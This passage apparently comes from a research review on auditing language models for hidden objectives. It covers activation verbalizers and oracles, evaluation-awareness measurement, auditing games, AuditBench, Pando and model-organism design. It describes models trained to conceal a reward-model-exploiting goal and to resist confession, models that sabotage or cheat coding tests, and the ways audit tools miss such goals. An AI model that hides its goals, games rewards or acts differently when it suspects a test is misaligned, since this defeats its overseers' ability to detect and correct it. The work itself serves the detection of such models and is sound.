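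Lek and colleagues developed Flow-NLA, which also gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation with random noise added. It rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, a description that rules out north now helps. On three open models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth of unsupported claims, and its descriptions had fewer writing defects. But it still rewards whatever helps predict the activation, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that unsupported wording may help.

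Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewarded accuracy directly. They gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers of the target model and a summary of earlier positions in the text. After 500 rounds of training, they added 50 more in which a language-model judge rewarded verifiably true claims and penalized verifiably false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate. When the researchers used the judge throughout training, however, the descriptions became vague and hedged, which made them hard to prove wrong. The judge also had no evidence for checking claims about a plan or a goal.

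They also found that scores on every test rose over the first 100 rounds of training, but some then fell even though reconstruction continued to improve. One test whose scores fell was whether a description mentioned a plausible method for a maths problem that the model had solved without writing out any steps. Another was whether a reader could infer from the descriptions when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training may replace information useful for auditing with information more useful for rebuilding the activation. Developers should therefore use tests like these, rather than the FVE, to decide when to stop training.

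Another of their tests checks the NLA's description against a known fact about the target model. The model sees 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marks the correct option, followed by one in which the square marks a wrong option. If the model gets the last question wrong, the researchers ask it again without the square. A different answer shows that the square misled it. A judge then has to work out from the NLA's description whether the square misled the model.

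This test is closer to an auditor's problem than a comparison with the text is, because it concerns why the model gave its answer. The scores did not improve after the first 100 rounds, or with any of the changes to the NLA. Bazzani and Mossing think activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

Dingeto changed the target model instead of the NLA. His method, RECAP, adds a training objective that keeps chosen facts easy to read from the activations. A probe, a simple formula fitted to detect one fact, can then check what the verbalizer writes. In Pythia-160M, a small model, the share of words that the verbalizer reported correctly rose from 6% to 44%. The probe gave a true claim a higher score than a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% in the ordinary model.

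He also tested the probe against an adversary that replaced a true word in the description with whichever false word damaged the reconstruction least. This removed about 87% of the usual penalty for a lie in the reconstruction score. The probe still ranked true claims above these lies 95% of the time, compared with 51% in the ordinary model.

RECAP protects only facts that developers select in advance, so it would not help with a goal nobody had thought of. It also has to be part of the model's training. A probe may also read a fact that does not affect what the model does. When Dingeto altered the stored content, the model's behaviour hardly changed.

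### Two faults of activation oracles

Suppose an auditor asks an activation oracle whether the shopping assistant prefers supplier A. The oracle might work out from the activations that the conversation is about laptops and mentions A, then guess that the answer is yes. Bauer and colleagues call this text inversion. The guess may be correct, but the auditor could have made it by reading the conversation.

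To detect text inversion, the auditor can put the same question to a model that sees only the text. In one test, Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle of the original design why a target model was about to abandon its line of reasoning. The oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. The second score was higher than the target model's own score when it answered the same question from the full text. An auditor who gives the oracle too few activations may therefore underrate it.

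Denamganaï proposes a stricter test, in which the investigator adds numbers to a model's activations but leaves the transcript unchanged. Someone who reads only the transcript can do no better than guess, so an oracle that beats guessing must be using the activations.

The question can also distort an oracle's answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple changes in wording moved the scores up or down by about 10%. In one case, they asked about the model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, and the oracle's answer was a fabricated explanation about memorable brand names.

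Asking the same question several times filters out some of these inventions. On a secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but these were only 19.4% of all cases. Yes-or-no questions need a different remedy, because some oracles answer "no" to almost everything. On a test for flattery, one oracle was right only half the time, but it gave "yes" a higher probability in a true case than in a false one 83% of the time. The auditor should compare these probabilities across cases instead of relying on the "no".

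Repeated questions would not reveal an oracle's blind spot, since the oracle can leave out the same thing every time. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) reports a blind spot where the researchers might have expected an oracle to be especially skilled. They trained models to give clues to a secret word without naming it, then compared oracles that had learned from different models' activations.

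| Activations the oracle trained on | Secret word named correctly |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret word | 94% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% |

The oracle trained on the same secret word did worst. A probe could still find the word in that oracle's activations, so the information had reached the oracle, but its answers left it out. One possible reason is that the word was present throughout training, so attending to it never helped the oracle tell examples apart. The differences between oracles were smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about the word, and these models were harder for every oracle to interpret.

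This makes it harder for a company to audit its own model. If the shopping assistant favours supplier A in every conversation, an oracle trained on those conversations might learn to ignore that habit. The company could train a second oracle on an earlier version of the assistant, from before anyone suspected a problem, and look for questions that the two oracles answer differently.

### Testing a belief nobody can observe

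Auditors often want to know whether a model thinks it is being tested, because it may behave better in a test than in ordinary use. In a blackmail test like the one given to Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail anyone, and its reasoning did not mention any suspicion that it was being tested. But one of the NLA's descriptions included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

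Nobody can look up what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should make evaluation awareness stronger or weaker and checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed with them. For each transcript, they took the descriptions of 50 random tokens from the model's responses. They counted the transcript as showing awareness if a language-model judge found a reference to a test in any of the 50. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97%.

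The researchers first compared tests with real use. The method flagged two of a sample of 50 Anthropic coding sessions with Claude, and both were conversations about designing tests. They took this 4% as the approximate false-alarm rate. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced any suspicion.

They then steered the model by recording how its activations differed between a prompt stating that it was being tested and a similar prompt without that statement, and adding or subtracting this difference while the model worked. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the difference raised the reading and subtracting it lowered the reading.

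Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just analysed a sample in the lab and wanted help with the result. The reading fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

All three results would be unlikely if the NLA were detecting something unrelated to testing. Šekrst and Geld object that "the model believes it is in a test" is still only one possible description of what it detected. An internal state that registers artificial prompts or exam formatting would respond to the same changes. The steering result is harder to explain through formatting, because the steering used a plain statement that a test was under way. But the steering could have brought up the subject of testing without changing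 what the model believed about its own situation, and the two false alarms show that the method can mistake the subject of testing for a belief that a test is under way. Researchers could separate the two by collecting more real conversations about testing and more tests that never bring up the subject.

The reading is also uncalibrated, because it depends heavily on how many descriptions the researchers take. If each description had an independent 1% chance of mentioning a test, taking 50 per transcript would flag 39% of transcripts, while taking ten would flag 10%. A reading of 20% therefore doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% chance to being in a test, or that it believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

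A low reading is not evidence that a model is unaware. On the blackmail test, the model voiced suspicion in more transcripts than the NLA flagged. The responses were thousands of tokens long, so a random sample of 50 tokens could easily miss a short remark, and even the descriptions of tokens next to such a remark did not indicate awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the reading only to compare evaluations or conditions.

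## Running an agent to find a hidden goal

All the methods so far require someone to choose what to examine. An auditor who has never heard of supplier A, for example, has no reason to read the shopping assistant's activations just before it names a supplier. In a full audit, an auditor starts with a model and perhaps a vague complaint, chooses tools, forms and tests hypotheses, and ends with a claim about what goal the model is pursuing. Researchers use auditing games, in which another team has planted a goal in the model, to measure how well people and agents do this.

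### Four human teams

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran with human auditors. To get a model whose goal they could be sure of, they first gave Claude Haiku 3.5 two kinds of extra training. The first kind used invented documents about a fictional Oxford paper that listed 52 errors supposedly made by all reward models. One error was giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even omelette recipes. Another, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report, was marking down advice to see a doctor.

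The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the 52 errors, and it also exploited errors they had left out. This is good evidence that it had learned to seek high scores and not just a collection of odd habits, because chocolate and doctors have nothing in common except the model's belief about how reward models score them. At first the model readily admitted this when asked, so the researchers trained it to conceal its reasons, partly by teaching it that reward models penalize such admissions.

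Four teams received the model without knowing how it had been trained. Only three could search a representative sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, every team learned of one of the 52 behaviours. Each then had to explain what caused it and list the model's other bad behaviours with the same cause. To answer correctly, a team had to explain that the model was exploiting errors in reward models and list all 52 behaviours.

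The three teams with access to the training data found the hidden goal, and the team without it did not. All three found the few documents in the data about reward models' errors. They could then read the errors listed there or ask the model to list all the ones it had learned about. The model would list them even though it hid its own use of them.

The teams tried many ways of getting the model to reveal its goal. They catalogued its odd replies and had it rate its own character, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also used prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model continue. When the prefilled text looked like a private note about what to leave out, the model sometimes added that it should avoid mentioning reward models. The model also revealed more when the researchers made it write the user's side of a conversation, because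 its training had taught it to keep the secret only as an assistant.

In the fastest team, one researcher used a sparse autoencoder to find the documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until they found one for reward-model errors. The researchers later searched the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence, and this found the documents just as well. The sentence and the documents are both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so finding the documents did not require access to the model's internals.

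The autoencoder did have an advantage when the auditor started from a symptom. A search for text similar to the chocolate omelette recipe returned other recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model errors. The researchers switched these features on and off and confirmed that the features caused the model to add chocolate.

Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. Only one team lacked the training data, and it might have failed for another reason. A real model may also have no small set of documents that explains what is wrong with it.

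### Replacing the human auditors

An agent can play such a game hundreds of times from the same starting position, while people can play only once because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic reported results for three auditing agents that do different parts of an auditor's work.

The first, an investigator, played the game described above with tools for chatting, searching the training data and examining the model's internals. It won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It often stuck to an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many investigations in parallel and had an outer process combine their findings. This raised the success rate to 42%.

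By comparison, if four independent investigations each had a 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). But the auditor would have four reports and no way to tell which was right, whereas pooling produces a single answer. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so the 42% may overstate its success rate on an unfamiliar model.

The second agent writes and runs a test for a behaviour that a researcher names, such as flattery. It does not look for unknown problems. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. The failures mostly involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

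The third agent holds hundreds of conversations with the target model to look for unwanted behaviour. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person then had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced. Anthropic used it in its pre-release audit of the Claude 4 models.

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic published in October 2025, also works through conversations. The auditor supplies seed instructions for what to try, such as posing as a customer and asking the shopping assistant whether any supplier pays for recommendations. Petri turns each seed into a multi-turn conversation and scores the transcript for how concerning or bizarre the target's behaviour was. It explores only the kinds of situation its seeds cover, so an auditor who supplied no seeds about shopping would probably miss the bias towards supplier A.

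A person still has to read the agent's results. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested five models with an internal version of Petri, including three they had trained to openly sabotage Anthropic's work. A researcher working with the agent's output identified all three saboteurs and cleared the two harmless models. The agent's own summary and average scores revealed only one saboteur. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but lost that evidence when summarizing thousands of them.

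### From brief to report

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the game with the invented Oxford paper to test whether an NLA would help an agent win it. Their audits illustrate the whole procedure of using an agent to find a hidden goal.

The researchers asked the agent to find the underlying cause of the target's misalignment and as many resulting behaviours as it could. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the published game. They varied its tools, which included conversation with the target, an NLA, a sparse autoencoder and a search of the training data.

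In a typical successful run with only conversation and the NLA, the agent asked for a recipe and noticed the chocolate. It then applied the NLA across the reply and found the behaviour described as an instance of "known reward model biases" or something similar. These descriptions appeared most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before the model had written anything. The agent could then test its hypothesis by asking the target which errors reward models make and checking whether the target exploited errors the agent had not yet seen.

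Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. To win, a report had to do more than list odd habits. It had to establish that the target knew of its biases as a documented fact about reward models, for example by naming the Oxford paper or by showing that the target's internals labelled a behaviour as a documented reward-model bias. Two researchers graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the grading instructions until Opus's grades matched theirs, and then used those instructions for every run.

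They also thought the grading instructions used for the 2025 agents gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause. The change may well be fair, but most of this evidence came from NLAs. Grading every report under both sets of instructions would show how much of the NLAs' advantage depends on the change.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA, and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. These rates are not comparable with the 13% and 42% from 2025, because the auditing model, its set-up and the grading all differ.

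The NLA was trained only on general text, so it had never seen the invented documents. But it started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained what the target had learned from those documents. An auditor could build an NLA this way for any model whose weights she has. By contrast, the 2025 agents could find the hidden goal with a sparse autoencoder trained on text that included the documents, but failed with one trained on text that did not.

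The layer also mattered. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs that read a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but never the reward models behind them. An auditor studying an unfamiliar model will not know which layer to read, so she should try several.

The NLAs helped agents connect a habit they had already seen with its cause, but did not significantly increase the number of habits the agents found. They would therefore be more useful to a developer who wants to know why a model behaves oddly than to one who needs a complete list of what to fix.

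Giving agents more training data to search did not always help either. Agents that could search only the first-stage data, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents that could search everything. The agents tended to assume that misalignment comes from the later stages of training, so they mostly searched that data when they had it. With only the first-stage data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. NLAs did not help these agents, but they raised the success rate of agents that had all the data.

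### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Testing a tool on a single game cannot show whether it works in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 target models by planting 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, with four versions for each behaviour. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in certain situations, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

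The researchers made the four versions by combining two ways of planting a behaviour with two ways of discouraging confession. To plant a behaviour by demonstration, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. To plant it by description, they trained the model on 40,000 documents reporting that tests had found the behaviour in a fictional assistant, then told the model it was that assistant.

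Many of the models confessed when asked. The researchers therefore collected prompts that produced confessions and had another language model rewrite the answers without the confessions. The milder treatment trained the target on the rewritten answers. The stronger one also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Both treatments included more demonstrations of the behaviour, and afterwards every model still showed its behaviour more than the original Llama did.

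The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and could always chat with the target and set its system prompt. Each of the experiment's 13 settings added at most one tool. The agent investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A language-model judge counted the run as a success if any of the ten was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each target, for 896 runs per setting.

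Three of the tools get the target to write something other than an ordinary reply. They are prefilling, having the target write the user's next message, and text completion, in which the target continues plain text outside any conversation. The researchers also made an assisted version of each, in which a second language model writes a varied batch of prompts, runs the target on all of them and gives the results to the agent.

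| Tool added to plain chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted writing of the user's message | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without assistance | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

Assisted text completion, the best tool, succeeded in 58.0% of runs overall, but its success depended heavily on how the target had learned its behaviour. On models that had learned from documents, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the milder training against confession and 82.6% after the stronger. The other half of the models had learned from demonstrations, and the success rate on those must have been about 31%. The tool makes the target continue plain text, so it is naturally good at recovering documents the target trained on.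 The shopping assistant learned its habit from rewards for its behaviour, and no document described that habit, so an auditor should not expect a success rate near 85%.

White-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens, which turns an activation from the middle of the model into the words it would predict. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which were models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from demonstrations and had the same mild training. On models with the stronger training, the agent's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 points lower than with chat alone. Activation oracles and one kind of steering did best of the five, and each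 beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

The hardest targets had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training against confession. On these targets, nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

A tool can look much better on a single target than these averages suggest. One target argued against AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. Using plain chat, the agent identified this behavior in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards AI policy, it succeeded in eight. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two assisted black-box tools. But Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned their tools on 12 targets, including this one, so these results are weak evidence of how the tools would do on a new model.

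The target that favoured Anthropic's staff is a cleaner example, because the researchers had not tuned the tools on it. Plain chat rarely exposed the favouritism, and no white-box tool helped. When an assisted tool made the target write users' messages, the target made up users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different companies and found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version.

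### Why good tools did not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues had checked separately whether each tool's output contained useful clues. They give three reasons why some tools did well on this check but still failed to help the agent.

In two thirds of the runs that offered unassisted text completion, the agent never used it. The assisted version reliably exposed some of the behaviours planted by documents, but agents with the unassisted version found them in only about 15% of runs. With prefilling, agents tended to supply openings that the target would probably have written anyway, which defeats the purpose. The assisted tools did better largely because the agent did not have to decide whether to use them or what openings to supply.

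Some tools also distracted the agent from more useful work. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with plain chat. Half of them asked about ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents without Petri almost never raised. Petri was using its 106 default seeds, which mostly describe opportunities for serious sabotage and do not cover most of the planted behaviours. Steering a target towards honesty was worse, because the target often confessed to faults it did not have and the agent then investigated them.

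Finally, agents saw good evidence but failed to work out what it meant. One target cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only gave the expected answers to the known tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a direct clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Another target became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this plainly, but the agents mistook it for flattery.

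The third problem may shrink as models improve. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable one might draw the right conclusion from the same clue and use its tools more reliably. That could change how the tools compare, so the ranking in the table applies only to this agent, and choosing tools for a much better one would require a new test.

### What repeating an audit gains

An agent that succeeds in 35.5% of runs would fail three times in a row 26.8% of the time (0.645³) if the runs were independent and every target equally difficult. At least one of the three runs would succeed the other 73% of the time, so repeating runs looks like an easy way to improve an audit.

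But the successes cluster on easy targets. With plain chat, the agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, and it identified a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Repeating the audit adds almost nothing for the first behaviour, because one run is usually enough. How much clustering reduces the overall benefit of repetition depends on how unequal the targets are. In each of three invented cases that illustrate this, a single run succeeds 35.5% of the time on average.

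| Difficulty of the targets | At least one success in three runs |
|---|---|
| All equally difficult | 73% |
| Half found in 60% of runs, half in 11% | 62% |
| Some found in every run, the others never | 35.5% |

In the last case, a hundred runs would do no better than one. An auditor cannot tell from the average alone which case applies, and a real audit has only one target. If three runs find nothing, that target is more likely than before to be a hard one, and a fourth run of the same kind is less likely to succeed than the first was.

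Switching tools for a second run can help more than repeating the first. Petri's summaries lowered the overall success rate, but agents that had them caught the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for plain chat. They did worse on animal welfare, catching it in 37 runs compared with 60. Suppose an auditor does two runs, and that runs are independent within each behaviour. Two runs with plain chat would catch the deferring model 46% of the time, and one run of each kind would catch it 74% of the time. For animal welfare, the chance would fall only from over 99% to 97%.

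Each extra run also produces ten more guesses. In the benchmark, a judge that is given the answer picks out the right guess, but auditors in a real audit don't have the answer, so after three runs they have up to thirty guesses to test, most of them wrong.

### Tools, budget and access

The results favour starting with black-box tools that generate many varied prompts automatically instead of relying on the agent to think of them. For the shopping assistant, a second model could write prompts from several hundred imaginary customers with different budgets, products and reasons for buying, which might reveal a pattern in the recommendations. Someone who can reach the assistant only through its website could also run this test, but may not be able to prefill its answers or have it continue plain text.

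If the auditor has the weights, she should give white-box tools to a separate agent, so that a noisy tool cannot distract the agent using plain chat. An NLA is most useful once she has a symptom to apply it to. She could also use an introspection adapter, a small addition to the weights that makes a model state what it has learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted different behaviours in many copies of a model and then trained a single adapter that works on all of them. They report that it also works on models trained in very different ways, and that it achieved the best results to date on an existing auditing benchmark. The auditor should also try the adapter, like any such tool, on a model with nothing planted.

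The budget has to cover checking as well as searching. An auditor who can pay for ten runs but has time to test only ten guesses would do better to make fewer runs and test the resulting guesses properly. She should also spend some of her time reading the transcripts that score highest for strange or harmful behaviour, since the agent's summary may omit the one that matters.

A company that audits its own model can usually search the training data, and in the game with the Oxford paper this was the most reliable way to find the answer. The company should have separate agents search each stage of training, because an agent given all the data tends to look only where it expects the fault to be. For the shopping assistant, one agent might search the documents and another the rewarded conversations, where supplier A would appear far more often than its market share could explain. An outside auditor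 should ask for the same access before the work starts, and if the company refuses, she should state in her report that nobody searched the data.

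## Judging what an audit result shows

Suppose the company behind the shopping assistant receives an audit report stating that the assistant secretly favours supplier A and that the auditor discovered this using an NLA. Before acting, the company should find out whether the NLA uncovered anything that ordinary questioning would have missed, whether the auditor's methods work on goals that nobody planted, and how often those methods wrongly flag harmless models.

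### Whether internal access added anything

An agent with a white-box tool may succeed only because the model would have revealed the answer to anyone who asked. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 720 small models designed to separate what a tool detects inside a model from what the model's answers reveal about it.

Each model makes yes-or-no decisions from ten facts, such as whether to buy a car given its colour, year and horsepower. The researchers trained each one to follow a hidden rule that depends on one to four of the facts. A third of the models also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, and another third learned to give false explanations based on facts the rule ignores. The rest learned only to answer yes or no.

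Each agent saw an audited model's decisions in ten cases and wrote down the rule it thought the model followed. A second language model used that rule to predict the audited model's other 90 decisions. Some agents also received a white-box tool's output for the ten cases. Others received the audited model's own explanation, which the researchers got by prefilling its answer with "yes, because" or "no, because".

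Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the amount of information the tool's output provides about the model's next decision, beyond what the ten cases and the explanation already provide. It is measured in nats, and the result of a fair coin toss provides about 0.69 nats. The tool cannot raise accuracy if I is zero, and can raise it by at most √0.0025, or 5 percentage points, if I is 0.005.

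The limit applies to a perfect predictor. A real agent can also benefit from a tool that only points out something the agent overlooked in the ten cases, so an improvement doesn't prove that the tool found new information.

The table shows how many of the remaining decisions the agents predicted correctly. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points.

| Information added to the ten decisions | Model gives no explanation | Model explains truthfully | Model explains falsely |
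|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them matched or beat every white-box method. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradient methods such as relevance patching added roughly 3 to 5 points. These methods estimate how strongly each fact in the input affects the decision. The other white-box tools gave no reliable benefit.

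The unsuccessful tools mostly showed which facts were in the input, not which ones the model used. In the shopping assistant, such a tool might show "supplier A" because the customer had mentioned it, even if the name had no effect on the recommendation.

The accuracy figures understate how well relevance patching identified the facts in a rule. For models without explanations, it raised the agents' F1 score for naming the right facts from 62% to 78%. But the agents also had to find the exact cut-offs, such as how much horsepower was enough. When a rule used four facts, every method scored between 57% and 61%.

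Internal access helped most when the agent had little other evidence. When it had three decisions instead of ten, relevance patching gave a lead of about ten points on models that gave no explanation or a false one. Knowing what kind of rule to expect also helped. A simple program that assumed the rule was a decision tree scored between 76% and 79% without using the models' internals, close to the scores of the gradient methods.

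These models had two billion parameters, and the agents could not choose their own test cases, though an auditor normally would. An audit report should still include the comparison that Sheshadri and colleagues made for their tools, showing how the same agent does without the NLA. If the agent finds the preference for supplier A without the NLA, using the same number of questions, the NLA added nothing.

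### Whether planted goals resemble natural ones

Even a fair comparison may not carry over to a real model if researchers plant goals in a way that makes them easy to find. Most model organisms are finished models given extra training on one narrow subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this training changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. Amplifying the average change and adding it to the activations is often enough to make the model's output reveal what it was trained on.

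*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the training method matters. The researchers planted three harmless habits in small open models: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian dishes, and mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They planted each habit in up to seven ways. Six gave a finished model extra training on example conversations, documents, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with or without unrelated data. The seventh, integrated training, added the habit to data from one stage of the model's original training. This is probably closest to how a company's model would pick up a habit by accident.

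A model that shows its habit more often may be easier to audit, so the researchers adjusted the training until the versions of each habit appeared about equally often. They tried activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on 61 models. In most cases, the easiest version of a habit was substantially easier to read than the hardest. No training method always produced the easiest models to read, because the order changed with the habit, the tool and the original model. Integrated training often produced some of the hardest models, but models that had learned a habit by copying another model's answers were generally much harder still.

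A tool's success rate therefore depends partly on the method used to train the test models. If integrated training is the most realistic method, benchmarks that use narrow extra training probably make white-box tools look more effective than they are. The test models had only about one billion parameters, so nobody yet knows how large the effect is in the models that companies release.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose three criteria for a good model organism:

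- It shows the planted behaviour when it should, and not when the trigger is absent.
- It keeps the original model's knowledge and ability to hold a conversation.
- Its written reasoning and activations on ordinary prompts look like the original's. For example, a language-model judge should be unable to tell which of the two models wrote a piece of reasoning.

They applied these criteria to 80 of the Pando models that had learned only to answer yes or no. On average, these models kept 86% of the original model's conversation score but only 47% of its natural-reasoning score. One model gave no reason when asked to explain its decision. Asking a model to explain itself may therefore have looked less useful in Pando than it would with an ordinary model.

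Damage of this kind can hide a habit or expose it. When Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 models from the *Lottery* study, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). They also built 163 medical models that gave biased answers based on a patient's gender, age or race. The Jacobian lens revealed more about racially biased models when they had better medical knowledge, but less about gender-biased models when they were better at conversation. These are only correlations, but they suggest that no single correction to a benchmark score would make up for badly built model organisms.

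Advice on how to build better test models also conflicts. Minder and colleagues recommended mixing ordinary conversations into the training data to make the traces less obvious. Wang and colleagues found that this made the models' reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. They prefer to move the trained model's weights part of the way back towards the original's. In one of their models, moving the weights a fifth of the way back left the bias as frequent as before.

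A more basic problem is that some model organisms may barely show the behaviour they are supposed to have. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) preregistered two conditions for organisms on which to test a new method. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than the original model did, by a margin clearly above 20 percentage points after allowing for statistical uncertainty.

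Only 7 of the 13 AuditBench models checked met both conditions. The six that failed included models trained to flatter users, to promote themselves or to favour Russia's interests. The models checked were built on Qwen3-14B, so the result does not show that the larger Llama models in AuditBench have the same problem. A model could also fail because the original model already showed the behaviour that training was meant to add. For example, planted flattery is hard to tell apart from the original model's own flattery.

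Such failures can distort an audit's score. Suppose an agent identifies the behaviour in 5 of 13 models, a success rate of 38%. If six of the 13 never had the behaviour and all five successes were among the other seven, the rate among those seven is 71%. A benchmark should therefore report how often each model shows its behaviour, as well as how often agents find it.

### Testing explanations of behaviour nobody planted

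Researchers can avoid these problems by studying odd behaviour that models already have, but nobody knows the true cause of that behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, therefore judge an explanation by whether it helps predict the effect of editing the prompt.

Their procedure starts with prompts drawn mostly from real conversations with chatbots. The target model answers each prompt 30 times, and Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour in the answers. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B said that a piece of code produced random whole numbers from 2 to 9, when the actual range was 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers.

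An agent then edits the prompt to find the cause, usually running 10 to 15 experiments. In one case, the code used the names "max" and "min" for two numbers, although "max" was not the highest possible result. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, so the names had been causing it. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the explanation. An investigation costs about $1 to $2, not counting the cost of running the target model.

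The researchers turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would substantially change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times, but it could not run the edit itself.

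None of the three tools improved Opus's predictions. The researchers used 1,294 claims about Gemma to measure how often Opus gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one. Across all the settings they tried, adding a tool changed this figure by between −1.2 and +0.4 percentage points. The result was similar for a second target model and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. All four researchers had helped develop activation oracles, so they had little reason to look for a negative result.

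The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but not that the feature caused the behaviour. Among claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. Karvonen and colleagues think the same tools succeed in auditing games because a planted secret often shows up in the activations as a subject the conversation never mentions, so an agent can look for what doesn't belong. The cause of a natural mistake is usually in the prompt already, so it doesn't stand out in this way.

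They also question how much NLAs contribute by suggesting new hypotheses. They described four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with an NLA, including Claude's unexpected replies in Russian, and asked two older Claude models to guess the causes. For each behaviour, the right cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. However, the researchers already knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, and may have unintentionally included the most relevant details.

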